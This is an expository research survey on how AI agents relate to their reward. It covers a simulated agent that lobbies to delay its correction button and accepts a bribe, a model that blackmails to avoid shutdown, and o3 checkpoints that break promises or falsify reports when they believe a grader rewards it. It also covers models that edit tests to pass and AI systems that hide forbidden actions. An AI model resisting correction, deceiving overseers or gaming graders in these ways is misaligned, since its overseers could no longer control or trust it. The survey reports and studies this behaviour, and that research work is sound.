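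Hibbard's remedy was to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. Everitt and colleagues show that this raises the same question about later changes to the agent's model of the world. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the first number will then reward the opposite of what it did before. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining, while one that ignores later changes has no reason to.

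### A simulated agent that takes a bribe

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, makes the response to correction part of the reward function, so that an agent that protects the function also protects people's ability to correct it. Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which its reward falls by 2 for each petrol car. People normally press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can divert some production into lobbying for a delay. Without a safeguard, the agent lobbies, and with enough lobbying power it delays the button press for the whole 25-step run.

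The safeguard gives the agent a one-off reward when people press the button. The reward equals the value the agent would have expected without the press, minus the value it expects after the press. If these are 150 and 90, the reward is 60, so the agent's expected total is 150 whether or not people press the button. With this reward, the agent stopped lobbying.

Holtman's agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and it can predict its simulated world perfectly. When it could change the reward for electric cars before the press, it was indifferent to values below 2, since petrol cars would still be the better choice. It refused values of 2 or more, which could have changed what its successor built.

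Holtman then added a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the safeguard. The agent refused an offer of four cars but accepted six, and its successor went back to lobbying. The theorem assumes modification-independence, which the cat violates by rewarding the agent for the modification itself, so this result doesn't contradict it. A weasel that chews through the wiring can scramble the reward function without any decision by the agent.

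Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But a large penalty may also lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and it makes the agent vulnerable to blackmail. If someone threatens to change the function unless the agent hands over two cars, worth a total reward of 4, complying is worthwhile whenever the threat has more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being real.

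As a side effect, the safeguard makes the agent plan, before the press, roughly as if the press will never come. In one run the agent could have saved its electric assembly line by giving up a single petrol car, but it let the line fail and had nothing useful to do after the press. Holtman fixed this with a further penalty for losing equipment the agent would need then.

### Small errors that grow

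Holtman's agent never makes a planning mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that do. Such an agent may choose an action whose expected discounted value is up to ε below the best available. If it can't modify itself, its loss in any situation stays within ε. If it can, the value it loses from step t onward can reach

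ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

This happens because a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step. The agent can therefore adopt a successor that will behave very badly in the distant future and still be within ε of the best choice by its present standards. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. From step 67 on, the agent can lose the full value of 10. With γ = 0.5, it can lose everything by step 9.

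Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way, because an agent that plans perfectly still chooses successors that are optimal by its own slightly mistaken standards. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, its loss with γ = 0.9 is at most 0.2 at any time.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real agents will deteriorate so fast. Whether the deterioration matters also depends on why the designer chose the discount factor γ. If γ reflects how little the designer cares about the distant future, the total loss never exceeds ε. But if the designer chose γ only for technical convenience, the agent could end up useless by the designer's standards.

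### The agent as part of its world

In all these models, the agent modifies itself through a special action with predefined effects. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the agent separate from its environment, and that without the separation it is unclear what would count as self-modification. Holtman places the reward function inside the simulated world but leaves the machinery that plans with it outside, where the agent can't modify that machinery.

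*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in mind. Emmy lives in the world she acts on, has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, and is smaller than her environment. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and she can think about her own parts and change them.

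For Emmy, her future self is just another part of the environment, so keeping her own goals over time is not fundamentally different from building a machine that shares them. The realistic value function requires the agent to predict what its successor will do, but a much more intelligent successor may be impossible to predict in detail. People handle a mild version of this problem when they plan a route through a city but not each footstep, and trust themselves to work out the rest. The survey describes two problems with formalising this trust. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own proofs becomes logically inconsistent, and one that trusts its successor without a reason may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later.

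The realistic agent also compares keeping its goal with replacing it, although it will do only one. If it knows its own program, it may be able to prove which. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10. If the agent will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because the "if" part is false. The survey describes an agent that searches for proofs about its options, finds a proof of such a statement and takes the $5, which makes the statement true.

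Preserving a utility function also doesn't protect the things it refers to. An agent that scores how well it satisfies people's preferences could leave its function unchanged and still drug people to make their preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann also raised this danger.

### A memory that the world can edit

A utility function that scores histories needs a record of the history, even if the function itself never changes. In a physical machine, that record is stored in memory, which other things in the world can alter. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell if its memory had been altered.

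An agent could sometimes detect that its memory had been altered. If the memory contains an action that the agent's policy would never have chosen, the memory must be false. But suppose the agent acts for 100 steps, and the environment then erases the last 50 from its memory and changes the final observation that remains. The agent really took every action still in its memory, so this check would not detect the change. The environment can repeat this indefinitely.

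A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that the environment could still deceive a reward-maximising agent any number of times. In some environments, such an agent eventually settles into predictable behaviour, so the environment can work out what the agent would have done and write a consistent false history. They think a knowledge-seeking agent would be harder to deceive, because its actions stay unpredictable.

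They prove that an agent with an editable memory may need to act at random. In their example, the environment restores the same memory before each choice and rewards only an action that differs from the one the agent took at the second step. An agent that follows a fixed rule makes the same choice every time and gets no reward. If there are two possible actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets the reward about half the time.

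An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a regress. To judge where its present memory came from, it has to consider what it would have done in the past, which depends on what it would have believed then. Orseau and Ring propose a formula that averages over every possible sequence of past actions, but they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign probabilities to those sequences.

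*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) takes a more practical approach, extending the MDP so that the environment can change an agent's sensors, actuators and learning function. Standard methods failed to learn several toy problems of this kind. Miles designed an algorithm that learned some of them, accepting helpful modifications and avoiding harmful ones, but only under ideal conditions.

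### Where AIXI fails

AIXI is like Alexei in that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. The most direct way to make AIXI part of its environment is to use the version mentioned earlier, which predicts its actions and percepts together and which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that this version would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove how.

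Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample is an environment that repeats each action back as the next percept. A person would spot the pattern almost immediately, and standard AIXI learns it too. But they prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero, because its predictions keep falling short of certainty however many times it has seen the pattern.

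The shortfall is the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death. If joint AIXI scales up its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns this environment and every other deterministic one. So it fell short of certainty because it gave some probability to there being no next percept, not because it kept expecting the wrong percept. It is an open question whether the same repair works when the environment involves chance.

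The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. Their result shows only that the usual guarantee of learning is lost.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further in putting the agent inside its world. It defines a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that much can be learned about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. They prefer a variant called reflective AIXI, which can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, and which a randomised program can approximate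 ever more closely. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that could improve its own program.

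## A coin at the end of the level: when training fits several goals

AIXI, the realistic agent and the copy-centred agent all maximise something by definition, but nobody writes a goal into a trained network. A learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its actions earn plenty of reward. Someone who watched TD-Gammon play only experts couldn't have told what it had learned to aim for. To find out what a trained agent is aiming for, a researcher has to put it in a situation where two possible goals call for different actions.

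### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent that saw only the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

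The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent placed in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward function rewarded exactly what the designers wanted. The program that rode its bicycle in circles had a different problem, because it scored well on a bad reward function.

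The agent pursued the coin less than its score suggests. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been running into the coin by accident.

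When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and raising that percentage increased the likelihood further. Shah and colleagues found that if the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level.

Variety didn't always work so quickly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and kept going there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. As the region grew, the mice got better at finding cheese in other parts of the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

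A designer also has to know which feature to vary. In a third experiment, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The training data doesn't determine whether colour or shape matters, so even a person who had studied all of it would have had to guess.

### A wrong goal or no goal

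An agent that fails in a new situation may have stopped working, or it may be pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing these by asking whether the agent's path is better explained by an attempt to reach some goal or by a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths in a grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the researcher thinks to include.

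The CoinRun agent also learned more than one substitute for the coin. PPO trains a network both to choose actions and to estimate the value of each situation. Across 950 images from the game, the value estimate was high at the end of the level and did not discernibly differ between images with and without a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The value estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Its actions therefore fitted the goal of moving right, although its value estimates fitted the goal of reaching the wall.

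Shah and colleagues add a case that nobody had designed to go wrong. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which counts as a failure of capability and did much less harm.

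The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it could have noticed that its partner was misleading it. But no partner had ever been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to use the rewards to check one.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if a little extra training or prompting would get the system to do the intended task in the new situation. They don't require the system to contain any internal representation of a goal. They also caution that researchers built many of the known examples on purpose, so these show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

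### What an update does to the weights

The earlier discussion of inverse reinforcement learning concerned an observer who can't tell which reward function lies behind some behaviour. Here the learning algorithm has the correct reward function, and the ambiguity is in which policy it will find. A policy-gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, lets the agent act and then changes the weights θ. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, makes this change for each action a that the agent took in a state s:

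θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. G is the return that followed, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the return was high, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action in similar situations. PPO replaces G with an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, and limits how far one update can change the policy.

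A very small policy shows why this can't separate the coin from the end of the level. Suppose the agent only decides whether to run right or left, using two inputs. One input, e, is 1 because the end of the level is always to the right. The other, c, is 0.5 if the coin is to the right and −0.5 if it is to the left. It is weaker because the coin is small and harder to recognise. The probability of running right is

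p = σ(w₁c + w₂e)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the agent runs right and gets the coin, the update increases the two weights by

w₁: α · G · (1 − p) · 0.5

w₂: α · G · (1 − p) · 1

In training, the coin is always to the right, so w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁. If both start at 0, then w₁ is 1.5 when w₂ reaches 3. The sum is 0.75 + 3 = 3.75, and the agent runs right 98% of the time. If the coin is then placed on the left, the sum falls to −0.75 + 3 = 2.25, and the agent still runs right, away from the coin, 90% of the time. If the designer had rewarded reaching the end instead of the coin, every update would have been the same.

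If the agent happens to run left in a training level with the coin on the left, it gets the coin, and the update raises w₁ and lowers w₂. At this stage, such a level changes the weights nearly four times as much on average as an ordinary one, because the agent already does the right thing in ordinary levels and learns little from them. This may partly explain why a few randomly placed coins had such a large effect in the real experiment, though the real network is far more complicated.

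Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to recognise than the intended one, or that give more frequent feedback. The substitute doesn't have to match the intended goal perfectly in training. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped the agent earn reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

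### Optimised and optimising

Vladimir Mikulik described this kind of failure before the CoinRun experiment, in *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a 2019 talk. Mikulik distinguishes between being optimised for something and optimising for it. A manufacturer can optimise a bottle cap for keeping a bottle shut, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, and people do have goals, but few pursue reproduction as such. If they did, far more people would donate sperm and eggs. So knowing what a process selected a system for doesn't tell us whether the system has a goal, or which goal it has.

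Mikulik adds that the network usually doesn't use reward to choose its actions. The training process uses reward between actions to change the weights. In the formula above, G multiplies the update but isn't an input to π. Mikulik concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because a policy can't pursue something it can't directly access.

That conclusion is too strong. People had no direct access to their genetic fitness either, but a person who has read about evolution could decide to maximise it. A network that knows enough about the world could likewise form an idea of its reward without observing it. Access to the reward also isn't enough to make it a goal, as the agent that followed its partner shows. The more general distinction in *Utility ≠ Reward* doesn't depend on this argument.

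Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and predicts which goals networks will learn. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Turner doesn't expect the rubbish-collecting robot to become one, because each update builds on the parts of its network that recognise and grasp rubbish. Updates would strengthen thoughts about reward in the same way only if those thoughts were already guiding the robot's actions. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but later corrected this, because an update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and needn't strengthen every computation that was running at the time.

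Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

Theorems also guarantee that some learning algorithms will eventually find the best policy for a reward function. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to explore far more than any real agent could, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

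Turner also denies that reward expresses how good an outcome is. Potential-based shaping supports this, since the agent in the corridor got no shaped reward for pushing the right-hand wall, even though that was the reason for going there. On this view, a designer should choose rewards for their effect on the network, as a teacher chooses exercises, and needn't look for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

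### Networks that do pursue reward

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the world. Other methods represent reward explicitly. A model-based agent predicts the consequences of possible actions and picks the ones with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches for the moves most likely to win, and it is rewarded for winning.

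Such an agent maximises its own estimate of reward, which can be wrong in the same way as the CoinRun agent's value estimate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving the rest of the agent could then make matters worse. If the mouse plans with a reward estimate that favours the top right corner, a better map of the maze will help it reach that corner even when the reward is elsewhere.

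A model-free method can also produce a network that pursues reward. Suppose a machine has two levers. The good one gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the bad one on 20%, and occasionally they swap. A simple network without memory learns to pull whichever lever has given more reward, and after a swap it keeps pulling the wrong one until further training changes its weights. Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. If it starts by assigning a 95% probability to the left lever being the good one, the odds are 19 to 1. Each unrewarded pull of the left lever divides those odds by four, because the bad lever fails four times as often as the good one. After three failures in a row the odds are about 0.3 to 1, so the network should switch.

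Over many such games, policy-gradient training can produce a network that does roughly this with its weights fixed. The training only made successful actions more likely, but the resulting network uses reward to choose its next action. Cohen's agent, which learned unfamiliar video games from the score, would need the same ability.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking approach over time. Turner's example of the red object doesn't address this, because completing the task and earning reward always coincide in it. In another comment, Lukas Finnveden described how they can differ when people rate an AI's work, since the AI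 can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like.

Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano that the order of events matters. If the task and the reward go together in the first few examples, an agent might come to want either or both. An agent that already wants to complete the task might then avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Byrnes finds it hard to predict which will happen, so he thinks Turner should have claimed only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. The evidence so far supports this weaker claim.

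Reward is therefore one of the goals that fit the training data, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering with reward as a possible form of goal misgeneralisation. More varied training can't rule this goal out. Moving the coin separates running right from earning reward, but the agent still gets reward whenever it reaches the coin. If a faulty sensor ever gives the agent reward without the coin, the update will favour whatever produced the signal. Researchers have since tested whether language models learn to seek reward.

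### Training with reasons

Designers of language models can influence a model's goals in ways other than reward. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, and designers can then train it on more text of their choosing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this method at Anthropic, which develops Claude, to try to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

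They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had a model write new responses in which the AI did the right thing and also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

Another set of examples contained no temptations for the AI, which instead gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These examples worked as well as the larger set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The advice had to be good. In the final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate rose to 19%.

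They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the texts looked nothing like the tests. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The results fit Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the misbehaviour. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and they think that in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

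Training on near-copies of a test has the same weakness as always putting the coin next to the wall. A model that resists thousands of similar temptations may have learned to behave well in general, or only in scenarios of that kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the ones trained on temptations.

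Explanations may help because they distinguish between goals that lead to the same action. "I won't blackmail him" is consistent with more goals than "I won't, because it would wrong him and undermine people's control over AI." But a model could learn to write good explanations without acting on them. In these experiments, the model gave its reasons to the user and the tests measured what it did, so the results can't establish why it did it.

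Anthropic's researchers consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that weren't allowed. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside the network to investigate why models misbehave and to anticipate how training will affect them. In 2019, Mikulik had recommended looking inside the network as a more promising way to find out a system's goals than watching its behaviour. The work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers may learn less from what the models write.

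## Language models that follow what they believe the grader rewards

Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right. Designing such a test is harder for a language model that may have learned to seek reward, because doing what the designers want usually earns reward too.

A language model's reward comes from a grader, which is whatever scores its output in training or testing, such as tests that check whether code works or another model that rates answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its actions on what it believes the grader rewards.

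In one example, a user asks an unreleased training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

Models' written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this motive. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two training versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted on what the grader supposedly wanted in 39–42%. So in some transcripts they did this without mentioning a grader.

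### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes too. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company style guides, written as if some claim were true. They then train the model to predict this text, which tends to make it treat the claim as fact.

Their first claims concern harmless choices of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer for-loop, and the result is the same. The researchers train two copies of one model. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops, and the second copy's documents swap the two preferences. None of the documents describe how an AI responds to these preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both then do the same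 programming tasks, and the prompts don't mention anyone's preference. The grader gap is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored the documents would have a gap of 0.

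A habit already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers average the log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of R. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

Højmark and colleagues added the second preference because an earlier experiment failed. In that experiment, they gave each model documents about only one party's wishes. One of these models had previously learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might follow the grader because it concludes that users like whatever the grader rewards. This explanation is much less plausible when the documents state that users want the opposite.

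Comparing two copies also rules out other explanations. A general tendency to write comprehensions will appear in both copies, so the subtraction cancels it. Both copies train on the same amount of text about each style, so a model that writes comprehensions because it was recently trained on text about them will also have a gap near 0.

But the contrast can't guarantee that the documents about each party are equally convincing. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law. It is easier to believe that an automated grader rewards a coding style than that a company's executives have a strict policy on quotation marks. A model that doubted the executives' policy would follow the grader's preference for that reason alone.

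### Models with known preferences

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

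The gap was a less reliable guide on three longer or more complicated tests, where the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it towards users on every test. That is plausible, but someone who knew only the gap would have misjudged this model on three tests out of four. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than whether a single gap is above or below 0.

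The documents changed the models' behaviour as well as their beliefs. Before reading them, the three versions chose their favoured party's option in 67–72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards the figure was 37–46%, though each version still favoured its own party over the other two. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by members of the same team, describes another side effect in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers tried to teach the model that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too well on a test. Sometimes it concluded that developers had already done so, and it underperformed because it thought it was no longer clever enough.

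### Growth during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, saved at successive points during reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

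Averaged across tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. If training had only made the model more responsive to any preference it had read about, those gaps should have grown too.

The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but on a set of tasks that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that it had grown.

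They also looked for other causes. The late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned the documents' claims more often, so better recall might explain the growing gap. When they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, the average gap still grew, but this filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's answers on many tasks, leaving little to compare. The documents may also have become less believable during training, in a way that favoured the grader. The late checkpoint did rate them as slightly less realistic, but the drop was similar for all parties.

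A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, gave a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints tended to follow the grader's preferences, but the late one didn't do so more often. Højmark and colleagues explain that a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and try to give the answer the tester wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did this and wrote its code in the users' style. They also point out that the simpler version doesn't show the growth in reward-seeking they expected, but this is a weaker reason to reject it, because they set out to discover whether reward-seeking grows.

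A different kind of evidence supports the trend. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that over the same stretch of training, o3 wrote more and more about how its tasks were scored or monitored, even on a test where the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could open.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty in its place. In one test, an agent can finish a programming task only with a certain file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use it. It must then either break the promise or leave the task unfinished.

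One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The two checkpoints broke the promise at the following rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

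In a second test, an agent had to either falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, while the opposite belief nearly stopped it from breaking promises. One would expect this if the late checkpoint had already learned that graders usually reward finished tasks. However, the documents described situations much like the promise test, so the result may not extend to less similar ones.

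Højmark and colleagues did not measure the gap after OpenAI gave o3 safety training. OpenAI found that between the late checkpoint and the released model, misbehaviour in the report test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about scoring and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model's motives may have improved, or it may have learned not to write them down. In a test with an impossible programming task, the same kind of reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

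Safety training doesn't always remove the gap. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for safety before releasing it, but the unmodified model still had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions across the three opposing parties.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the grader scores, differs from reward-seeking. The program that rode its bicycle in circles exploited its reward function without any idea of what a reward was. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, gives the example of a model that has learned to always mark difficult tests as "skip", which could be a narrow habit that involves no thought about the grader. A reward-seeker, however, will do honest work if it believes that is what the grader rewards.

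Training a model to exploit its grader can still make it more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where they could get full marks by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues then measured their grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python tasks, again averaged over the three opposing parties:

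| Model | Gap before this training | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents about coding style didn't mention editing tests. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit tests, it would have had no reason to give more weight to the grader's preferences about lists, so it must have learned something broader. Kimi's result is harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company. On the promise test, Kimi's gaps between the grader and the other parties were small or negative.

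In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. Højmark and colleagues write that the model went on to misbehave in situations unlike those where it had cheated. Their explanation is that it had learned to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

A technique called inoculation prompting reduces this effect. During training, developers tell the model that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer means disobeying them. The exploit and its reward stay the same, so the technique's success suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes partly from what the model believes its developers want.

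OpenAI, by contrast, saw very little successful reward hacking in the stretch of o3's training described above, and found no misaligned behaviour when it ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on the model. So a model can come to think much more about its graders without often cheating them or showing the broad misbehaviour that Anthropic found.

### Do these models want reward?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained networks generally won't aim for reward. Language models have since often cheated, and many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. In December 2025, Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model that writes the expected answers into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to pass the tests, while one that overwrites its own reward function is pursuing the reward signal itself. Nearly all the known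 cases are of the first kind. When Anthropic's researchers gave a version of Claude a series of opportunities that led up to altering its own reward function, it almost never altered it.

Turner also doubted that a model's written reasoning could settle the matter. A model that writes about getting "higher reward" might mean only that it wants to do well, or it might be imitating what it has read about AI. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

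The grader gap partly answers this objection, because the researchers calculate it from what a model does under different beliefs, without counting exploits or interpreting the model's reasoning. The late o3 checkpoint also behaved much like Turner's reward optimiser, at least in giving up a task for reward. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though that meant leaving the task unfinished. The other copy had read just as much about honesty but usually broke its promise, so the amount of text about honesty can't explain the difference.

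But Turner's prediction is narrower: ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that both reliably prefers reward to completing its tasks in many different settings and tries to influence the reward signal itself. None of the o3 experiments tested whether the model would do that. They also don't show whether the model was pursuing the grader's verdict, the number the grader sends to the training process or the general idea of passing a test, since these always occurred together.

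The 2026 results are therefore compatible with Turner's prediction, but they make it less reassuring. A model can break a promise to its supervisor because it believes the grader would approve, even if the reward signal is not its goal.

Turner has also withdrawn one of the 2022 arguments, that an agent won't know about reward early enough in training to start wanting it. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a model will come to pursue reward.

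### Released models and their graders

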